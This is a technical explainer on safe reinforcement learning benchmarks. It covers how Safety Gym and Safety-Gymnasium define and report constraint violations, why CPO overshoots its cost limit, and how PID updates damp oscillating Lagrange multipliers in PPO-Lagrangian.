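# How often deep Lagrangian and trust-region methods violate safety constraints on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks

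## What counts as a constraint violation in these benchmarks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions using a rule called a policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Reward alone gives the agent no reason to avoid harm. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed will cut through a crowd if that is the shortest way.

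Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost that records unsafe behaviour separately from the reward, and sets a limit on it. Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lagrangian train on the reward minus a weighted cost, raising the weight while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. Trust-region methods bound how far a single update may move the policy, and one of them, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), builds the cost limit into each bounded update. How often these methods violate their constraints depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Under the standard definition, a policy can do something unsafe in every episode and still satisfy the constraint.

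### A limit on an average

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for research on safe exploration. In this framework, the designer specifies a safety limit and the algorithm handles the trade-off between safety and reward. Ray and colleagues object to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at every unsafe step for two reasons. First, a designer cannot tell before training which size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not ensure safe behaviour during training.

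The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold. Policies whose expected cost stays at or below every threshold are feasible, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. For their experiments Ray and colleagues fold every kind of unsafe contact into a single cost, which gives

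maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, and c is 1 if anything unsafe happens at that step and 0 otherwise. The episodic cost is the sum of c over an episode, d is the cost limit, and E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce.

This formula counts time steps with a violation, not separate accidents. A robot that stays in a danger zone for 25 steps gets the same cost as one that bumps into 25 objects for one step each. A light brush adds as much cost as a hard crash, and two contacts in the same step add no more than one.

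Many papers also define the constraint on a discounted sum of costs, in which later costs weigh less, but report the plain sum. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a policy that is unsafe in 2.5% of the steps of a 1,000-step episode has a plain episodic cost of 25 and a discounted one of about 2.5. A limit of 25 would hardly constrain the discounted sum, and the published scores make sense only as plain sums.

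### The suites and the libraries

Safety Gym, the task suite released with the 2019 paper, consists of simulated navigation problems for three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it must coordinate them to drive straight. Doggo has four legs and must learn to walk before it can attempt a task. Each robot has three tasks: Goal (reach a series of target circles), Button (press whichever button is lit) and Push (push a box into a target circle).

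The robot should avoid hazards (circles on the ground that it can enter), fragile vases, rigid pillars and moving objects called gremlins. In the Button task, pressing a wrong button also counts as unsafe. Level 0 has no dangers and is used for debugging, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Across all robots and tasks, levels 1 and 2 give 18 constrained environments, each named by robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1. The designers also chose which objects carry a cost. For example, the robot can hit the vase in PointGoal1 without incurring one.

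The software draws a new layout at the start of each episode, which keeps an agent from memorising one safe path. The expectation in the formula is therefore taken over layouts as well as over the agent's own randomness. A policy can stay under the limit on average while going well over it on crowded layouts, if it stays far enough under on the easy ones.

Safety Gym depended on a software package whose maintenance ended after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite on newer software and enlarged it. They added two robots (Racecar and Ant), further navigation tasks, versions in which the agent sees only camera images, versions with several agents, and the velocity tasks, which now make up a good part of most published comparisons. In a velocity task a simulated body such as Ant, Hopper or Humanoid earns reward for running fast, and the cost is 1 in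 every step in which its speed exceeds a set value:

cost = 1 if √(v_x² + v_y²) > v_limit, otherwise 0

For bodies that move along a line, the speed is |v_x|. These tasks have no randomly placed obstacles, so whether the agent violates the constraint depends on how it controls its own body. In a navigation task, it must also detect and avoid obstacles it has not encountered before. A score that pools the two kinds of task mixes rather different skills.

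The same paper introduced SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and ran them on the new tasks. OmniSafe is a separate library of algorithms and has no tasks of its own. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (*OmniSafe*, 2023) wrote it because the code OpenAI released with Safety Gym covered only four algorithms, had received no updates and relied on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. They tested their implementations of the algorithms on Safety Gym and on velocity tasks. A published score for "PPO-Lagrangian" therefore measures one library's implementation of the algorithm.

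### The number 25

Safety Gym reports costs but sets no limit on them. Ray and colleagues left the limit to each system's designer, and in their own experiments used a limit of d = 25 for every robot and task. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so this permits unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps. Ji and colleagues also used 25 for all their algorithms in 2023. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) still use it in *CRAX*, a suite whose navigation and velocity tasks are derived from Safety-Gymnasium. They call a policy safe when its mean episodic cost over 128 test episodes is below 25.

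Applying the same cost limit of 25 to every task does not hold them all to the same standard of safety. Ordinary PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which maximizes reward and ignores cost, shows roughly how much cost an unconstrained agent incurs. In the runs of Ji and colleagues, its episodic cost was about 48 on PointGoal1, 399 on CarButton1 and 944 on the Ant velocity task. Meeting the limit therefore means roughly halving the cost on PointGoal1 and cutting it by 97% on the Ant task. The larger cut does not make the Ant task harder, since slowing down may be easier than steering around hazards, but a large percentage reduction in cost may be a poor measure of how close a policy is to the limit.

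Researchers disagree about whether the cost limit should be above zero. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and that the limit marks this point. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a positive limit for things like battery use or wear, where some cost is acceptable if it stays low on average. Where any cost stands for a catastrophe, such as a robot striking a person, they consider no amount acceptable and regard a positive limit as a tuning setting that has been made part of the problem statement.

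Both arguments can be right, because a requirement never to strike anyone saturates at zero. But the saturation argument doesn't explain why the limit should be 25, and many of the costs in these suites represent collisions rather than wear. It seems best to read 25 as a convention that makes results comparable, since nobody derived it from a judgement about tolerable harm.

### Five ways to report the cost

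The simplest measure is the final episodic cost, the average cost per episode at the end of training. Researchers compute it differently. Tomilin and colleagues average 128 test episodes of the finished policy, Ji and colleagues use 10 evaluation iterations over several training runs, and Wagner and colleagues use the last 50 training episodes. These are all estimates, so when a policy's true average is close to the limit of 25, sampling noise can determine whether it passes. This matters because Ray and colleagues rank every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, regardless of reward.

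Ji and colleagues also divide the final cost by the limit, so a value of 1.00 is exactly at the limit and 1.50 is 50% over it. This ratio is easy to read and still shows how far below the limit a policy ends.

Safety Gym's normalised violation discards that information and keeps only the excess:

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C_PPO − d)

C is the policy's final episodic cost, C_PPO is that of unconstrained PPO on the same task, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result is 0 for any policy within the limit and 1 for a policy that exceeds it by as much as PPO does. Because the formula sets negative values to zero before averaging over tasks and runs, a run far below the limit cannot offset one far above it.

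The measure's weakness is that its denominator, PPO's excess cost, differs greatly between tasks. If the PPO costs above are used in place of Safety Gym's own, a policy that ends at a cost of 35, ten over the limit, scores about 0.43 on PointGoal1 and about 0.03 on CarButton1. A small average shows that a method removed most of PPO's excess cost, but not that it stayed within the limit on most tasks.

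None of these measures covers what happened during training, which matters if the agent learns on a real machine. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost of the training run divided by its number of steps. With the usual settings, a run whose average episode satisfied the constraint has a cost rate of at most 25/1,000, or 0.025. They prefer the rate to a sum of violations because it corresponds directly to how many unsafe things happened. They argue that costs inside the allowance should count too, since equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. The rate can also be compared between runs of different lengths, though they admit that a very long run can average away a bad beginning. A more serious flaw, which they also admit, is that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a run whose cost is constant, although the unstable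 run is clearly worse. *SHAPO* (2026) still plots cost rate against reward on PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

Cost regret, the fifth measure, deals with part of that flaw. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, define it, for a single constraint, as

cost regret = sum over training iterations of max(0, expected cost of the current policy − d)

Only costs above the limit add to the regret, so an iteration far below the limit does not make up for one above it. Because the total grows with the length of training, it is meaningful only when compared with another method's total over the same number of iterations. Milosevic and colleagues express it relative to CPO's.

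Three invented training runs show how the measures come apart. Each has 100 iterations, episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25.

| Training run | Cost rate | Cost regret | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode costs 25 | 0.025 | 0 | Within the limit |
| Under every policy, half the episodes cost 0 and half cost 50 | 0.025 | 0 | Within the limit |
| Policies alternate: all episodes cost 0 in one iteration and 50 in the next | 0.025 | 1,250 | 0 or 50, depending on when training stops |

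All three runs have the same cost rate. Cost regret is different for the run whose cost swings from one policy to the next, but it is the same for the other two because, like cost rate, it is calculated from each policy's expected cost.

### What the average leaves open

With a limit of 25 on average episode cost, a policy satisfies the constraint even if it is unsafe in 2.5% of the steps of every 1,000-step episode. A policy that alternates between episodes costing 0 and 50 also satisfies it, despite exceeding 25 half the time. So does a policy that has no unsafe steps in 39 episodes out of 40 and is unsafe at every step of the fortieth, since 1,000/40 = 25. The average only limits how often high-cost episodes can occur. Because costs are never negative, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more. A policy listed as "constraint satisfied" in a results table may therefore still have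 committed violations, and any particular episode may have cost more than 25.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which an optimal policy under an average constraint is erratic. The agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage and lets it choose again, or go right, which ends the episode. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay at 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 each time is also optimal and earns the same average reward. However, one in six of its episodes has no damage, and about as many have 10 or more units. The first policy has to keep track of the damage already done. Safe reinforcement learning methods can make this possible by adding the remaining damage budget to the agent's observations, as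 *Saute RL* (2022) does.

Trained networks show the same gap between the average and the single episode. Wagner and colleagues report, beside the mean cost, the share of episodes with no violation at all. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero on level-2 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the Circle task with the Car robot its mean cost was 22, within the customary 25, and 86% of episodes were free of violations. The other 14% must then have averaged around 157 unsafe steps each. On the Hopper velocity task the mean cost was only 2.9, but 42% of episodes contained a violation. Judged by mean cost, the Hopper policies are much the safer; judged by the share of clean episodes, the Car policies are. (The figures are averages over five training runs that differed a good deal among themselves.)

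Stricter definitions exist. Ray and colleagues themselves mention limits on the probability of a high total cost, on the average over the worst episodes, and on the expected cost in each separate state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out an "almost sure" version, in which the total cost of an episode must stay within the threshold with probability 1:

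P[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ ξ] = 1

where γ is the discount factor and ξ the threshold. This bounds every episode, though a threshold above zero still allows some unsafe steps in each. Wagner and colleagues go further and require that the probability of any unsafe step at all be zero.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a constraint that falls between these and the average. The agent must remain in a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. A suitable limit on expected cost can imply this constraint, but the two are not equivalent. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so guaranteeing 95% clean episodes through the average alone would require a cost limit of 0.05, which is 1/500 of the usual limit of 25. A policy with 95% clean episodes could also fail the usual limit, because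 if it were unsafe at every step of the remaining 5%, its mean cost would be 50.

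## Why does CPO exceed the cost limit when its theory bounds the violation?

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) proves a bound on how far one update can push the cost above the limit. At ordinary settings the bound is too loose to rule anything out, and the practical algorithm only approximates the update that the bound covers. The paper still reported experiments in which CPO kept the cost close to the limit, but Ray et al. (2019), with Achiam again a coauthor, found that CPO missed the limit on virtually every Safety Gym task.

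### The TRPO update

CPO extends *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman et al., 2015). TRPO limits how much each update may change the policy's behaviour, because one bad update can ruin a neural network policy that took millions of steps to train.

Its main ingredient is the advantage, A(s, a). This is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, minus the expected future reward if it follows that policy from the start. A new policy π′ improves on the current policy π by exactly

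J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a) over the states and actions of π′

where J is expected discounted reward and γ is the discount factor. The trouble is that this average runs over the states the new policy would visit, and there is no data on those until somebody runs it. TRPO uses the states that the current policy visited instead. Researchers call the resulting quantity a surrogate. It has the same value and gradient as the true one at the current policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but the two can drift apart as the policy changes.

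TRPO therefore maximises the surrogate only within a trust region, the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over states, is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01. For a single action drawn from a normal distribution of fixed width, this lets the mean shift by up to about 0.14 standard deviations. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the original theory bounded the divergence in every state, and that averaging was one of several approximations that made the algorithm practical.

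### One CPO update

CPO adds a surrogate for the cost. The cost advantage A_C has the same definition as A, with cost in place of reward. From the current policy π_k, the ideal update is to

maximise the average of A(s, a)
subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × average of A_C(s, a) ≤ d
and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ

J_C is expected discounted cost and d is the limit. Both averages use states from the current policy and actions from the candidate policy.

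In practice, the algorithm first runs the current policy to collect a batch of episodes. From these it estimates the current cost and both advantages, with the help of further networks that learn to predict future reward and future cost. Solving the ideal problem exactly would take too much computation for a policy with thousands of parameters. CPO replaces the two surrogates with straight-line approximations around the current parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one:

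maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here x is the change in the parameters, g and b are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, c = J_C(π_k) − d is the current excess over the limit, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. With one constraint, the solution has a closed form, x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ. The weight ν on the cost gradient is a Lagrange multiplier. CPO calculates ν from scratch at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next.

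The largest change in predicted cost that one step can make inside the trust region is m = √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b). What CPO does depends on how far the current cost is from the limit, compared with m. With a limit of 25, and m set to 8 for illustration, there are three cases:

| Estimated cost of the current policy | Update |
|---|---|
| Below 17 | The ordinary TRPO step, since no step in the trust region can reach the limit |
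| From 17 to 33 | The step with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most 25 |
| Above 33 | A recovery step, since no step in the trust region can get back to the limit |

The recovery step is x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b))·H⁻¹b. It gives the largest predicted reduction in cost that the trust region allows, regardless of its effect on reward.

CPO ends each update with a backtracking line search. It evaluates the surrogates at the proposed parameters without the linear approximation and shortens the step until they satisfy the constraints. This check reuses the batch already collected instead of running the new policy, so if the batch misrepresents the cost, the line search can accept a step that breaks the limit.

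### What the bound permits

Achiam and colleagues first derived a stricter update that guarantees a cost within the limit, provided training starts from a policy that satisfies it. This update adds an error term to the predicted cost, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and so allows only tiny steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and plausible values for the other quantities (those in the worked example below), the error term is about 1,400 times the square root of the divergence. A policy one unit of cost below its limit could then move by a divergence of only about 0.0000005, roughly 1/20,000 of the usual 0.01, even if its predicted cost did not rise.

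CPO drops the error term from the constraint and relies on the trust region to keep the error small. What remains of the guarantee is Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The left side is the expected discounted cost of the updated policy π_{k+1}. On the right, d is the cost limit, δ is the size of the trust region and γ is the discount factor. ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions. This is the most that expected future cost could change if the agent followed the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards. Proposition 1 gives the corresponding bound for reward, which an update can lower by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is defined from the reward advantage.

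The square in the denominator does most of the damage. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over a long future. The other arises because small differences in action accumulate, so that the new policy ends up in states the old one rarely visited. (Milosevic and colleagues give the bound with one factor fewer, but only because they multiply all costs by 1 − γ.)

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, √0.02 is about 0.141, the numerator is about 0.0140, and dividing by 0.0001 gives a permitted excess of about 140. But if the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, the discounted sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a policy that was unsafe at every step would satisfy the bound. The experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization" (2017) used γ = 0.995, which makes the bound even looser. With the same δ and ε_C, the permitted excess is about 563, while the largest possible cost is 200.

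A value of 0.1 for ε_C is reasonable, since it takes only one state in which the new policy's choice of action adds a tenth of an unsafe step to the expected future cost. For the bound to permit an excess of only 2.5, roughly the discounted equivalent of the usual limit of 25, ε_C would have to stay below 0.0018 in every state.

The bound describes the worst case, and actual updates may land much closer to the prediction, so a loose bound doesn't itself cause violations. But it gives no useful assurance either way, and whether CPO respects its limit becomes an empirical question. The proposition also doesn't fully match the benchmarks. It assumes exact averages and an exact solution of the ideal update, and it doesn't cover recovery steps, where no such solution exists. It also bounds discounted cost, while Safety Gym limits the undiscounted sum.

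### Where the excess comes from

Sampling noise is the easiest source to quantify. In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) trained CPO on Safety Gym's Goal task and reported the mean number of violations and an estimate of the mean over the worst eighth of episodes. They calculated the second figure from the mean and variance, so the standard deviation between episodes can be recovered from the two figures. For the Point robot, the mean is 20 violations per 1,000 steps and the standard deviation is about 23. Safety Gym's batches for Point held 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. With that standard deviation, the average cost of a batch has a standard error of about 4, so a policy whose true cost is 25 will quite often appear to have a cost of 21, and CPO would use the difference as room to increase reward.

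The advantages are noisy too, and how an implementation estimates them matters a good deal. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, has a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight it gives to costs observed far ahead rather than to the network's predictions. Higher values bring more noise and less bias. Achiam and colleagues found that for the ant and humanoid robots they had to keep this setting below 1 for the cost. At 1, the algorithm greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps, presumably because a small correction then looks sufficient when it isn't. They used 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

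Kim and Oh saw something similar in their own trust-region method, TRC, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes. With its risk setting at 1, TRC scored about the same as at 0.97 but had more violations, which they attributed to the larger variance. TRC is closely related to CPO, so I expect the same effect in CPO, though this result doesn't prove it.

Noise of this kind averages out over many updates, but if the predicted cost is always a little too low, every update will overshoot by a little. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this underestimation with a variant of CPO that keeps the same trust-region update but replaces the cost advantage in the constraint.

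Linearisation error probably matters less, because the line search checks each proposed update against the surrogates without linearising them. But the line search cannot remove the gap between the surrogate and the true cost, which arises when the new policy reaches states that are missing from the batch.

An infeasible starting policy explains violations early in training. A freshly initialised network need not satisfy the limit, and each recovery step lowers the predicted cost by at most m. In the example above, with m fixed at 8, a policy that starts at a cost of 100 needs at least ten updates to reach 25. An infeasible start can't by itself explain why a policy is still over the limit after ten million steps.

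Milosevic and colleagues blame CPO's overshoot on noisy cost advantages and on how the constraint enters the update. When the policy's cost is far below the limit, the constraint has no effect and CPO updates the policy exactly as TRPO would. Once a single step could reach the limit, the update tends to follow the constraint boundary, as the summary of CPO in *CSPO* (2026) also describes. The policy therefore reaches the limit without slowing down and stays there with no margin, so any error in the wrong direction causes a violation.

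They tested part of this diagnosis on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. In one variant of CPO, a policy that had exceeded the limit kept taking recovery steps until its cost fell to 80% of the limit, instead of returning to maximizing reward as soon as it could. This margin reduced violations. Their own method, C-TRPO, reshapes the trust region so that the constraint takes effect earlier. Even without the margin, it had lower cost regret than CPO had with it. Both results support the idea that CPO runs too close to the cost limit. The evidence on noise is less direct because it comes from an experiment on C-TRPO, in which adding noise to the cost estimates increased cost regret on the Ant velocity task.

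### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues used two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle, but each step outside a narrow central strip incurs a cost of 1, and an agent that followed the whole circle would spend most of each lap outside the strip. In Gather, the agent earns reward by collecting apples, and each bomb it picks up adds a cost of 1. They trained a point mass and a four-legged ant on both tasks, and a simple humanoid on Circle only. They used five seeds for the point mass and ten for the others. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 in Point-Gather to 10 in Ant-Circle and Humanoid-Circle.

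"Constrained Policy Optimization" mainly compares CPO with primal-dual optimisation, a Lagrangian method given the same trust-region updates. It also tests TRPO with a fixed penalty on cost and unconstrained TRPO, which broke the limits and so confirmed that the constraints mattered.

CPO approximately enforced the constraint in all five combinations, and for the point mass its cost followed the limit almost exactly. The Lagrangian baseline also usually finished within the limit, but it sometimes exceeded the limit during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost was acceptable until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. The fixed penalty was even more sensitive to its setting. In Ant-Circle, a weight of 1 led to huge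 costs, while with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

In these results, Achiam and colleagues constrained an enlarged cost because they expected approximation errors, except in Point-Gather, where episodes last only 15 steps. They trained another network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added this probability, with a weight, to the plain cost. The main learning curves show the enlarged cost. Since the added term is never negative, a policy that keeps the enlarged cost at the limit has a true cost at or below the limit.

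They also compared CPO with and without the predictor, this time measuring the true cost. The predictor made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error. Without it, CPO was "nearly constraint-satisfying", meaning some excess remained even on these tasks.

### Why Safety Gym gave a different result

Ray and colleagues left the failure predictor out. They found that CPO removed less than half of unconstrained PPO's excess cost on average, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it, and they noted that this contradicted the 2017 result. Their explanation is that approximation errors keep CPO from satisfying the constraints and that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They present the greater difficulty as an inference, and they ran no experiment to separate it from the other changes, of which there were several:

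| | 2017 experiments | Safety Gym, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Circle and Gather | Goal, Button and Push, with a new layout each episode |
| Cost in the constraint | Cost plus predicted risk, except in Point-Gather | Cost alone |
| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
| Full-length episodes per batch | 50 to about 3,300 | 30 for Point and Car, 60 for Doggo |
| Units in the two hidden layers | 64 and 32 | 256 and 256 |
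| Seeds per task | 5 or 10 | 3 |

The most obvious explanation is that CPO ran on Safety Gym without the predictor, which did reduce the true cost in the 2017 comparison. But the excess it removed there was small, and CPO followed the limit closely in Point-Gather without it. Batch size may matter as much. Each batch had more than 3,000 episodes in Point-Gather, but only 30 for the Point robot in Safety Gym. For the same spread between episodes, a hundred times as much data cuts the standard error by a factor of ten. Humanoid-Circle is a partial counterexample, since CPO coped there with perhaps as few as 50 episodes per batch, although it had the predictor. Settling the question would require running CPO on Safety Gym once with the predictor restored and once with much larger batches.

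Approximation error alone also doesn't fully explain the violations, because TRPO-Lagrangian uses a similar trust region and similarly noisy estimates but kept to the cost limit far better. One plausible reason is that CPO doesn't keep track of past violations, so if its predictions are wrong in the same way at every update, it repeats the same mistake. In TRPO-Lagrangian, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so the penalty eventually becomes large enough to bring the cost back down.

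## Why does cost oscillate under Lagrangian methods, and does damping the multiplier help?

A Lagrange multiplier corrects a persistent violation by accumulating past excess costs, and this running total takes time to build up and run down. The multiplier is at its peak when the cost first returns to the limit, so it pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cost rises again. Making the multiplier also respond to the current excess damps these swings, and it removed most of them in the first experiments with this idea. The benefit was much less consistent in later comparisons.

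### From a cost limit to a changing penalty

The Lagrangian combines expected reward J(π), expected cost J_C(π) and the limit d using the multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to minimise L. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit, so the constrained problem becomes a max-min problem of choosing π to maximise the minimum of L over λ.

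Lagrangian methods solve the problem in the opposite order, minimising over λ the maximum of L over π. For a fixed λ, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc at each step, because the remaining term λd doesn't depend on the policy. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C(π) − d), so a step that lowers L is

new λ = max(0, old λ + η·(J_C(π) − d))

where η is the step size. With η = 0.01 and a cost 10 above the limit, the multiplier rises by 0.1. (Researchers usually call this gradient ascent, because it goes uphill when they write the problem as minimising negative reward.)

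PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian alternate between the policy and multiplier problems without fully solving either. In the procedure described in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the agent collects a batch of episodes, updates the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and then takes one step on λ using the average episode cost. TRPO-Lagrangian keeps the policy update within a KL trust region, while PPO-Lagrangian clips the objective so that large changes in an action's probability bring no further gain. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) uses the same multiplier step but subtracts λ times the cost from the reward itself, so a single value network learns to predict the combined quantity. When λ changes quickly, that network's predictions go out of date. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore uses separate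 networks for reward and cost. It also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates.

The designer still has to choose the starting value of λ and the step size, and faces the same trade-off between reward and violations as with a fixed penalty. OmniSafe recommends no single setting and notes that different tasks need different ones.

### What the convergence results promise

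Two theoretical results are the usual justification for this procedure. Paternain and colleagues showed in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap, meaning the min-max and max-min problems have the same optimal value. Tessler and colleagues, who introduced RCPO in 2018, proved that under certain assumptions training converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint. Their proof uses two timescales, with the multiplier changing much more slowly than the policy so that the policy can adapt to each value of λ.

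Neither result limits the cost of the individual policies reached during training. Suppose there are only two policies, A with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, and B with no reward and no cost, and the cost limit is 25. The best solution picks each with probability one half, for a reward of 5 and a cost of 25. The min-max problem also has the value 5, at λ = 0.2, so the duality gap is zero. But the best response is A at any λ below 0.2, which is 25 over the limit, and B at any λ above 0.2. If the multiplier hovers around 0.2, the agent will switch between the two policies and meet the limit only on average over training.

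The two-timescale condition can make early violations worse. If λ starts near zero and must change slowly, the agent trains almost entirely on reward for a long time. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

### A toy model of the oscillation

A model with two variables is enough to produce the swings. Let x be the excess cost, J_C − d, and let λ* be the multiplier at which the cost neither rises nor falls. Assume that the cost falls when λ is above λ* and rises when it is below:

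dx/dt = −a·(λ − λ*)
dλ/dt = η·x

Time t counts updates, and a measures how strongly the multiplier moves the cost. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ = −aη·x

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. It oscillates forever, with a period of 2π/√(aη) updates. For a = 1 and η = 0.01, the period is 2π/0.1, or about 63 updates. Suppose λ* is 2, the limit is 25, and training starts with the cost at the limit and the multiplier at zero:

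| Update | Cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 16 | 45 | 2 |
| 31 | 25 | 4 |
| 47 | 5 | 2 |
| 63 | 25 | 0 |

The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, so when the cost returns to the limit at update 31, the multiplier is twice what it should be. The average cost over the full cycle is exactly 25, but cost regret grows by about 400.

A faster multiplier makes the swings smaller. With η = 0.04, both the period and the height of the swings halve, but they still never die out. To remove them, the multiplier also has to depend on the current excess:

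λ = η × (accumulated excess) + K_P·x

The equation for x then becomes

x″ + aK_P·x′ + aη·x = 0

The new middle term acts like friction. With K_P = 0.05, each cycle is about a fifth as large as the one before, and with K_P = 0.2, the cost settles without oscillating.

The toy model leaves out delay, noise and the multiplier's floor at zero, all of which matter in practice. If every policy update uses the multiplier from before the latest cost measurement, the undamped swings grow by about 37% per cycle instead of staying the same size. A proportional term passes noise straight to the multiplier. With K_P = 1, a sampling error of 4 in the batch's average cost, which is realistic for 30 episodes, moves λ by 4 at once. The floor stops a long safe period from building up a negative multiplier, which would reward the agent for unsafe steps.

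It also has no curvature. Stooke and colleagues start from a more general equation, which Platt and Barr derived in 1988 for minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x now stands for the parameters being trained:

x″ + A·x′ + αg(x)∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Here α is the multiplier's step size and A is a matrix built from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If A is positive definite, it damps the system, which then converges, though it may oscillate on the way. The toy model is the case A = 0. For neural networks, A is not guaranteed to be positive definite. A proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, which never reduces the damping.

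### PID updates

Engineers have long had names for these terms. A rule that responds only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and slow oscillation is its typical fault when somebody tunes it badly. Stooke and colleagues saw that the usual multiplier update is exactly such a controller, and replaced it with the standard remedy, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

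Δ is the current excess over the limit. I is the running sum of excesses, with a floor at zero. D is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

For example, take K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01, with a limit of 25. If the cost has just risen from 30 to 35 and the running sum is 100, the multiplier is 1 + 1 + 0.05 = 2.05. If the cost then drops to 20, the sum falls to 95 and the multiplier falls to −0.5 + 0.95 = 0.45. The ordinary update would have lowered the multiplier only from 1 to 0.95, leaving the penalty nearly unchanged even though the cost was already below the limit.

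In the toy model, a two-sided derivative term with K_D = 3 halves the first overshoot but doubles the period, because it slows every change. Stooke and colleagues let the term act only when cost is rising, so it doesn't slow a policy that is becoming safer.

They tested these rules with PPO on Safety Gym, where the ordinary update made the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, on most of the tasks. In DoggoButton1, with K_I = 0.01 and cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, the cost swung repeatedly around the limit. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the swings at all four limits. At the limit of 200, derivative control also removed the initial overshoot and slowed the rise towards the limit.

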